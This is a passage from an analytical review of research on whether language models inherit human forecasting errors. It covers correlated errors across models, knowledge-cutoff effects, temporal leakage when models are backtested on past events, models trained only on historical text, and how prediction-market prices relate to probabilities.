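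The model also shared some errors with these groups. Investors tend to extrapolate, expecting high returns after prices have risen. The correlation between expectations and the previous year's returns was 0.17 for individual investors and 0.32 for the model, and both sets of expectations were negatively correlated with the returns that followed. Professional forecasters tend to under-react, revising their forecasts too little when news arrives. Bybee concludes that the model does this as well, but the test is indirect. The model's reading of the news predicts the professionals' errors, but so would the reading of someone who reacted to the news in full. Bybee could not measure the model's own under-reaction because it forecast only directions, not numbers.

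Because the news was in the prompt, the results reflect how the model forms expectations as well as what it has stored. Memorized history is an unlikely explanation, since the correlation with individual investors was 0.46 over 79 weeks of news that appeared after the model's training data ended. Bybee considers two other explanations, that the model learned a fixed way of reacting to news or that the articles themselves are biased. If journalists write more hopefully after the market rises, even a neutral reader of their work will seem to extrapolate. In later remarks published by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Bybee said the model didn't seem to understand that good news about profits should raise share prices at once instead of later. A model could learn that mistake from investors, but the prompt's wording also encouraged it by asking whether news "will increase"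 the index without specifying when.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, repeated the comparison with surveys on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using news from 2000 to 2021. The correlations were broadly in line with Bybee's for 13 of 14 quantities. The exception was the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Gemma's correlation with changes in the professionals' forecasts of this rate was −0.20, compared with 0.34 for GPT-3.5. During the 2008 financial crisis, Gemma predicted that the rate would rise because investors would flee to safe assets. Such a flight normally lowers the rate, and the model also didn't account for the central bank's rate cuts. Professionals expected the rate to fall, so Gemma can't have inherited this error from their consensus.

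Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, compared a model with individuals instead of averages. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play the CFO of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, then compared its ratings with the 6,075 that the companies' real CFOs gave between 2002 and 2025. Within a quarter, the real ratings varied more, with an average standard deviation of 16.5 points compared with 12.3 for the model's. The ratio of the model's standard deviation to the real CFOs' averaged 0.75. It was 0.90 for CFOs whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 0.26 for CFOs answering for the first time.

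A narrow spread of predictions is not by itself evidence that the model falls back on an inherited consensus, because any good predictor gives similar answers when it knows little about each person. If predictions can explain a share R² of the variation in a quantity, the best predictions have a standard deviation √R² times the quantity's own. The model explained 10% of the variation among first-time respondents, which gives a ratio of about 0.32, close to the observed 0.26. This is only a rough guide, because the 10% covers all quarters together. The CFOs' individual ratings have never been public, so the model can't have memorized them, although it may have learned their average mood from the survey's public reports.

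### Three models and 568 forecasting questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) makes a more direct case that models inherit human errors. Its data come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and can see the crowd's combined forecast. Spiro asked three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

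The models' errors had a correlation of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro also left out 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average was then 0.78. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that they amount to one forecaster with some noise added.

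In a second study, Spiro tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and measured how far the crowd's forecast moved between the end of October and February. It tended to move toward the forecasts the models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But it also moved toward the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no detectable effect of the models. He estimated that the crowd closed 2.3% of the gap between its forecast and the models', with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. If the true effect was 2.3%, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it, so the result doesn't rule out a small influence.

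The third study compared the biases of models and people by subject. Biases are in percentage points, and a positive figure means that forecasts of "yes" were too high on average.

| Subject | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
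| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT, the correlation between the models' biases and people's was 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited these biases from human writing, since people could hardly have picked them up from chatbots that didn't exist yet. This is the closest the study comes to evidence of inheritance, but the correlation is based on five data points and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). Excluding technology, which had 16 questions, lowers it to 0.55. After ChatGPT the correlation was −0.28, and the change was not significant either.

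### The outcome that every error shares

The correlation of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks. Two models that forecast the same event are compared with the same outcome, so subtracting it from both forecasts makes their errors move together. Suppose that half the events happen, which gives the outcomes a variance of 0.25. Two forecasters know nothing about the events and choose their probabilities independently, each with a variance of 0.04. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the independent forecasts add 0.04:

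r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

These two forecasters have nothing in common, yet their errors correlate more strongly than those of Spiro's models.

Real models do know something about the events, which reduces the effect of the outcome. Let d be the difference between a model's average forecast for events that happened and its average for events that didn't. If the forecasts are otherwise independent, with variance s², the correlation becomes

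r = 0.25(1 − d)² / [0.25(1 − d)² + s²]

With d = 0.3 and s² = 0.04, r is 0.75 and the error variance is 0.16, which matches the models' Brier scores and average biases. Spiro's result could therefore arise even if the models shared almost nothing beyond the outcome. But d = 0.5 and s² = 0.10 fit the same scores and give an r of only 0.38, which would mean the models share a good deal more. The published averages aren't enough to tell which pair of values is closer to the truth.

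Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters and says the models' correlation is three to five times higher. That comparison is fair only if the human figures measure the same kind of error on similar questions.

The other two studies have a similar problem. In the second, Spiro subtracted the crowd's earlier forecast from both its later forecast and the models' forecast. If the earlier forecast happened to be too high, the crowd would tend to lower it, and the models' forecast would also look low by comparison. This can produce a positive correlation between the two differences without any influence from the models.

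In the third study, if two fewer of the 16 early technology events had happened, the biases of people and models on those questions would both have risen by 12.5 points. Chance outcomes like these make the two sets of biases resemble each other. They may also explain why the resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT. Spiro compared people in both periods with a single set of model biases, which presumably came mostly from the earlier questions, since there were about three times as many of them.

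Spiro's models might still have learned human views of these questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that training text may contain human forecasts of the events a model is later asked to predict. But the three models weren't just repeating the Metaculus crowd's final forecasts, since the crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 and the models scored 0.16 to 0.18.

### Sounder measures

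A simple correction is to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so independent forecasters would have a correlation of zero. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this approach for factual claims, recording whether each of 15 open-weight models accepted claims that were all false. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25, so the models share errors but are far from being noisy copies of a single forecaster.

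Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found more shared error when 15 small and medium-sized open models estimated unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of objects of some kind in the world. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 had an error of 1. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their answers toward about a million. Their errors therefore correlate because they all depend on the true value, much as errors in Spiro's data all depend on the outcome. After removing this trend, Fortuna and Bertalanič still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on each question.

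Another measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Easy questions that both get right can't inflate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this rate is higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

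A shared misconception in the training text could lead two models to choose the same wrong answer, but so could a badly written question or a wrong option that is nearly right. Models may also favor certain positions in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for such preferences by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong, which shows how often two models would match by chance. In one comparison between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model, the number of matches was not significantly higher than chance, with only 12 shared errors to test.

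Comparing developers could help identify the cause. If the errors come from text that all developers use, they should be about as similar across companies as within one. If they come from a company's own post-training, they should be more similar among that company's models. The evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* links more similar errors to having the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated across providers as within them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between model families. They list similar training text, the nature of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of the shared errors. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%, so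 most of the shared error has some other cause.

Other kinds of forecasting models also make highly correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the errors of models forecasting US COVID-19 cases often correlated above 0.95 within a group of similar models. Those models were built for one task and used much the same case counts, so similar data and methods can evidently produce similar errors without any inherited opinion.

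To show that a model inherited a crowd's opinion, a researcher would need a third forecast, based only on the evidence available when the crowd made its forecast. The researcher could then test whether the crowd's forecast helps predict the model's forecast after controlling for this benchmark. Subtracting the benchmark from both forecasts and correlating the differences would bring back the original problem, because both differences would contain the benchmark.

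### How many forecasters is a panel worth?

Correlated errors also limit what people gain by consulting several models. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

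m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | 3 forecasters count as | 10 count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine models that judged the same 1,000 or so items. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced its error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and right on average for each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%.

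For Spiro's three models, which have a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives the equivalent of 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly below the 1.3 that Spiro reports. But the two ignorant forecasters above had a correlation of 0.86, and three like them would count as only 1.1, although they formed their views independently. When ρ is calculated from errors that include the outcome, the formula describes how much averaging improves the Brier score. Much of that score comes from uncertainty about the event, which averaging cannot remove. Estimating how many separate views a panel contains requires calculating ρ from a measure that removes the outcome.

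The formula also does not account for a bias that all the forecasters share. Spiro's models all leaned toward "yes", and averaging their forecasts would not remove the average lean, whatever the correlation between their errors.

### Good models that disagree

Models with similar scores often give different answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with about 12,000 questions. Models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66% of the questions, and those that scored above 60% disagreed on 16 to 38%. The choice of model can change the result of a study. When eight models marked the essays from a trial of a school reading program, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

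This is evidence against the idea that models are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent, since models can disagree often and still tend to get the same questions wrong. If two models each get 70% of questions right and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 42% of questions, so they will disagree on at least that many. If two models with that accuracy disagree on 38%, the correlation between their errors must be at least about 0.1, and if they disagree on 16%, it must be at least about 0.6.

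For probabilities, the value of disagreement has an exact formula. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for an average forecast p̄ of an outcome y:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

When several models' forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so averaging gains nothing if they all give the same probability. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches as home win, draw or away win. Averaging improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, so a model's probabilities usually differed from the group's average by about four percentage points. This close agreement may just reflect shared information about the teams.

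Other studies tested which models add most to a group. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, found that a measure of how often two models are right on the same questions, adjusted for their accuracy, helps predict the gain from combining them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a simple statistical model to combine 15 language models' forecasts and tested it on 94 newer questions. The weight it gave each language model correlated at 0.48 with the independence of that model's errors and at −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. With only 15 models, the first figure falls just short of statistical significance. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

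Aitchison and colleagues compared models' forecasts, rather than their errors, on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while xAI's Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more from them. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the team's score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok's forecasts may have differed because its pretraining did. All five models received search results with their questions, which could also explain some of the similarity between GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi.

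## What the knowledge cutoff does to a model's probabilities

Models can also share errors because their training text ends at about the same date. If a model's training text stops in the spring of 2026, its probabilities can't reflect Newsom's later loss of his lead, however well it uses the earlier evidence. The cutoff limits both the evidence and the opinion behind a model's probabilities. It is also much less sharp than the single date developers publish.

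### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer's stated cutoff is a rough guide for users. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers don't publish these dates to help researchers separate past from future events, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them. Answers from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied any knowledge of later events, but such denials are weak evidence. Only the release date is a firm limit on what a model knows, and only if the developer doesn't later add news to the model's instructions.

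A model's knowledge of a subject can also end well before its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) use "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular resource ends. In their hypothetical example, someone asks for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code dates from 2022. Effective and stated cutoffs differed drastically for many of the models they examined. One reason is that each new copy of the web in Common Crawl, a widely used source of training text, includes many old pages. Another is that developers try to remove duplicate documents before training but often miss slightly different versions of the same page.

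Even a perfect collection of text would cover the most recent period less fully, because people keep writing about a period for years. News reports appear at once, while books and academic papers take much longer. In *Total Recall?*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past values of four economic statistics. For most of them, the errors roughly doubled in the year before the model's cutoff of April 2024.

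Models' medical knowledge declines over a longer period. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. The more recent the current guideline, the less often models chose its recommendation. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, perhaps because older guidelines have collected more citations. Models can sometimes guess a new recommendation, which might hide a drop. If expert opinion changes shortly before the cutoff, little of the training text will reflect the new view, and the model may still give the old one.

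### What year a model takes it to be

A forecast depends on how much time is left. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year and hasn't happened yet. Its probability of happening by the end of 2028 is 41% for a forecaster at the end of 2023, but only 19% for one at the end of 2026:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

A model that counts from the wrong year can therefore be far off even if it has the yearly chance right.

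*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) measured this starting year in two ways, the first of which uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", the most likely next word should be "was", and after "In 2040 there", it should be "will". The implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs together are more likely than past ones. In 13 models without post-training, it differed from the true training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method from *Dated Data*, which looks for the date of the text that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

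The second way to find the year a model assumes is to ask it. Before post-training, two sizes of OLMo 2 gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their training text ran to 2023. After training on sample answers, both gave 2023 every time. When the researchers moved every year in those answers forward by 200, the smaller model gave 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

Many developers put the current date in the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A small OLMo 2 model trained to use such an instruction stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses was right for only 1.7%. In nine newer models, the second figure ranged from almost zero to 53.3%. A model told that it is December 2026 may therefore repeat the date correctly and still treat 2025 as the future in other ways. These experiments tested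 verbs rather than forecasts, so they don't show how much the mismatch affects probabilities.

### Old and new figures in one answer

When sources from different dates disagree, a model may mix them. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's economic growth and revises it later. Crane and colleagues found that Claude recalled inflation and unemployment since 1990 very accurately but missed many of the quarterly swings in growth. They then tested which version of the growth figures it recalled, using the years 1980 to 2019. On average, its answers behaved like these mixtures:

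- asked for the revised figure: 0.41 × first estimate + 0.59 × revised figure
- asked for the first estimate: 0.66 × first estimate + 0.34 × revised figure

If the first estimate was 2% and the revised figure 3%, the model would tend to answer about 2.6% to the first request and 2.3% to the second. Crane and colleagues think this happens because much of the training text doesn't make clear when it was written or which version it refers to.

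Opinions could blend in the same way. Suppose that specialists once gave a claim a 20% probability and now give it 60%. A model that drew equally on text from both periods would answer 40%. Nobody seems to have measured this for probabilities, and growth figures differ from opinions in that each has an official source. But such blending would make an inherited credence hard for researchers to recognise, because the model's answer would match neither the old consensus nor the current one.

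### Views that have since changed

A knowledge cutoff can distort a model's probabilities in two ways. The probabilities can reflect a view that later events have overturned, or the training text can contain an outcome the model is supposed to forecast.

Forecasts about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad are a clear example of views that could go out of date. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A hypothetical model trained on text up to 2022 that repeated the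 superforecasters' figure would have described their opinion accurately but received a Brier score of 0.95 on the question, where 1 is the worst possible score.

One surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was unreasonable, since events with that probability sometimes happen. But superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three other tests. Across all four outcomes, their probabilities averaged 9.7% and the experts' averaged 24.6%. The same people underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about green technology, and a model that inherited their views would have made both errors.

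A current model can recall the Olympiad result, but it may still inherit opinions about questions that remain open. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models consistently give about 10%, although people disagree widely. The models may have inherited this figure from published estimates in their training text, but newer models' answers might also reflect some knowledge of their own capabilities. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it used one English prompt and did not test models trained without the published estimates. Part of the agreement may also come from rounding, since models tend to reuse a few numbers.

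Newer models also do not necessarily repeat the low expectations of 2022. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 forecast that the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027.

Language models sometimes repeat medical conclusions that have since been revised. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, updates its conclusions as new trials appear. In 2011, for example, it found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and in 2019 it found that they may help slightly. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed and asked eight models whether the evidence supported the claim in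 each, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time.

This sounds worse than it is, because a model that chose among the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, and the other two did the opposite. The evidence that models favor old verdicts is therefore weak, although there is good reason to expect it from their training text. In the corpus behind OLMo 2, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. An overturned finding can still be mentioned more often than the newer one long after a better study has appeared.

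The test by Guan and colleagues shows a clearer bias toward old advice. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the other two wrong options 2.9% combined. Yet when the researchers asked what a guideline from a particular earlier year recommended, models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate as on current guidelines. The models evidently retain enough old advice to choose it wrongly, but often don't retain when it applied.

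As with stomach ulcers, an outdated answer suggests inheritance only if the training text already contained the evidence against it. In the study of Cochrane reviews, the training text probably did, since all the models had cutoffs in 2023 and most of the latest verdicts were older than that. But a model could have given the old view a much lower probability without changing its answer.

Models often fail to fully adopt new evidence supplied in the prompt, even when they recognize it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models updated guidelines and asked for recommendations. The small model Qwen3-4B recognized the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully adopted it in only 58.5%. Even for the strongest model, the gap between recognition and full adoption was 20.1 percentage points.

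### Hindsight that looks like foresight

Testing a model's forecasts on past events can cause temporal leakage, in which a forecast draws on information from after the date it is supposed to be made. For example, if researchers ask a current model to forecast, as if it were 2022, whether AI will reach gold level at the Olympiad by 2025, its training text may already contain the answer.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trace how an outcome can affect a model's forecast through its training text. For a question about July 2025, what happened that month both determines the answer and leads people to write articles. If the training text includes those articles, information about the outcome enters the forecast, even if the question is not in the text. An article about a later achievement can have the same effect if that achievement would have been unlikely without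 an earlier one in July 2025.

To show how much a little leakage matters, they assume that it pulls an honest forecast h some fraction w of the way toward the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

If a model gives weight w to the leaked outcome and the rest to the forecast it would have made without the leak, its squared error falls by a share of w(2 − w). If that forecast for the Olympiad was 2.3% and w is 0.5, the model answers 51%, and its squared error falls from 0.95 to 0.24, which is three-quarters of the possible reduction. The answer looks more like the judgment of a forecaster who saw in 2022 what superforecasters had missed than like a memorized fact.

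Under this assumption, leakage improves scores most when an outcome surprised people and the training text covered it well. Questions about such outcomes are also the best test of whether a model inherits consensus probabilities or tracks the evidence. A leaked outcome can make a model seem to have weighed the evidence and resisted a mistaken consensus, even though it would have repeated the mistake if its training text had ended earlier.

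Crane and colleagues looked for leakage in the economic forecasts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they told the model to forecast from an earlier date, using only what people knew then, its errors were similar to those of professional forecasters and often smaller. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it was free to recall the actual figures, which may be a sign of leakage. But a good forecaster might also beat the professionals, so accuracy alone doesn't prove leakage.

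They therefore looked for a pattern that forecasting skill alone could hardly produce. They asked the model for one quarter's growth, told it to ignore anything later, and checked whether its error was related to the next quarter's surprise, meaning the part of that quarter's growth that professionals had failed to predict. A simple comparison found no relation. After they accounted for current and earlier growth and professionals' expectations, the model's estimate for the current quarter tended to be higher when the next quarter's growth was better than expected. They call this evidence preliminary because it appeared only with those adjustments and relies on the professionals' forecasts being close to the best possible.

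### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If an instruction could restore a model's earlier state of knowledge, researchers could ask any current model for its credences as of 2022 and compare them with the opinions of that year. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether instructions can do this, using nine models and more than 470 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. Without the instruction, the models scored much better on the first group. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

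The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Elections and wars receive far more coverage than company results, so models probably learn their outcomes more firmly in training. Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage, because models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

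The 52% probably overstates the failure. The earlier questions had resolved by April 2024, at most 15 months after the date in the instruction, while the later ones resolved more than two years after it. A model that had truly forgotten everything since January 2023 would still find the later group harder. Zhang and Stadie identify a related problem with comparing scores before and after any cutoff, since models legitimately know more about the period just before it. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the human crowd, on the older half of the questions.

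Li and colleagues make a better comparison by testing two models on the same questions. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, which had a September cutoff. On questions that postdated both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. Question difficulty can't explain that reversal, but DeepSeek may have benefited on the earlier questions from knowing the recent background as well as the outcomes.

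Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to separate the effects. One is to check for a sudden jump in error exactly at a model's cutoff, where memory of outcomes stops but background knowledge should fade only gradually. The other is to subtract the change in score of a similar model, whose training text contains none of the outcomes, from the change in the tested model's score. They applied these methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five models that the usual comparison would have flagged, they found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries, though the methods could have missed small leaks.

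The clearest evidence comes from questions that nobody could have answered in advance. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the model a pretended current date before a disaster or other unexpected event, then asked for the event's exact date. When the pretended date was one week before the event, GPT-4o answered correctly 67.3% of the time, or 38.0% when explicitly warned not to use later information. When it was one year before, the figures were 12.1% and 3.5%.

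Liu and colleagues also asked for share prices a year ahead, counting only prices that the model had memorized. The warning cut the share of GPT-4o's answers that were suspiciously close to the true price from 86.6% to 7.2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share was still 43.9% with the warning. GPT-4o's answers also moved further from what informed people expected at the time, as their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491.

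A fair comparison between a closed-book forecast and a prediction market must use the market's price on the date of the model's knowledge cutoff (the cutoff-matched price).

### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They then measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times:

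surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They measured models' surprise at 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For TypewriterLM and two other historical models, surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff, but it stayed nearly flat for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on text about the whole period.

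Some later information still got into the training text. Talkie can produce a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to long-running publications that a library catalog had dated by their first volume. Even by a lenient standard, leaks appeared for under 1% of later events. But by a strict standard, the best version of TypewriterLM correctly described only 6.2% of events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for Talkie, so weak recall may be hiding some leaks.

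Modern ideas can also enter a model through post-training. Talkie's developers used current Claude models to rate its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building the sample answers from words in the historical sources. A researcher who wants a verbalised probability from a model with a 1930 cutoff needs the model to hold a conversation, and so has to consider whether learning to do so exposed it to modern ideas.

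A model's surprise at a sentence is also different from its credence in the event described. A sentence can be improbable because the event seems unlikely, but also because it contains a new word or an unfamiliar name, or because there are many other ways to describe the same thing. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probability of a description is the credence in the event multiplied by the probability of that wording if the event happens. Lowering the credence from 90% to 1% would then add only log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, of surprise. Over a 100-byte description, that is 0.065 bits per byte, and a single word such as "television" might easily add more. The rise in Talkie's surprise at the 1950s and 1960s could therefore reflect new vocabulary as much as unexpected events.

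Luo and colleagues measured the effect of style by taking a test in which models choose the most likely ending to an everyday scene and rewriting part of it in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A better measure of expectation would compare two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as the name of an election's winner. Even then, the model might give one name a higher probability because writers mention it more often.

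The yearly models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the last problem. Their cutoffs run from 1999 to 2024. The researchers gave each model a list of three successive US presidents and asked it to complete the next entry. No model gave the right name for an election after its cutoff, which is some evidence against leakage from later text. (The 1999 model answered "Obama" for 2020, but his name was already in the list.) But the 2005 model answered "George W." for 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. The Constitution barred George W. Bush from a third term, so nobody in 2005 expected him to win in 2008. The model repeated a familiar name rather than the expectations of the time.

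*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing period opinion. Its 866 questions are based on texts from 1831 to 1930, and some ask for a particular person's point of view. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would judge the British politician Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. On questions that called for a short passage in a given voice, Talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Training on old text therefore helps a model match the opinions in that text. But the questions don't ask what people expected to happen, so a good score can't show that a model reproduces the forecasts of its period.

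A model trained on historical text can represent only what survives in print. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that conversations with such a model don't establish what the population of the time believed. This matters less for inheritance, which concerns the opinions in the training text, whoever held them. A researcher could collect predictions printed in 1930, ask Talkie about the same events in several period wordings, and test whether its probabilities follow the predictions more closely than the evidence then in print would justify.

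The yearly series could, in principle, show credences changing as opinion changes. All its models learned to follow instructions from the same examples, so differences between them should come mainly from the text of the years between their cutoffs. But the cutoffs don't suit two of the most promising tests. The stomach-ulcer case requires a model whose text stops around 1990, after Talkie's cutoff but before that of the first yearly model. The CIA's statement about COVID-19 came in January 2025, just after the last yearly model's cutoff.

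## Model forecasts compared with prediction markets

A prediction market records a price after every trade, so researchers can look up what traders thought on the day a model's training text ends. Expert surveys rarely allow this, because each records one group's views in a single month. If a model inherited the market consensus, its forecasts should be close to that day's price.

### From a price to a probability

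Suppose a Polymarket contract that pays one dollar if a candidate wins the 2028 nomination costs 21 cents. A trader who puts the candidate's chance at 30% expects to gain 9 cents by buying the contract, and a trader who puts it at 15% expects to gain 6 cents by selling it. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance. A price of 21 cents therefore implies a probability of about 21%.

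The average trader may believe something else. In a simple model that the economist Charles Manski analysed in 2006, every trader stakes the same sum, either on the event at a price of p or against it at 1 − p. Each contract needs someone on both sides, so the bets match only if a share p of the money backs the event. The price then shows only that a share p of the traders gave the event a probability above p. Their average belief could lie anywhere between

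p² and 2p − p²

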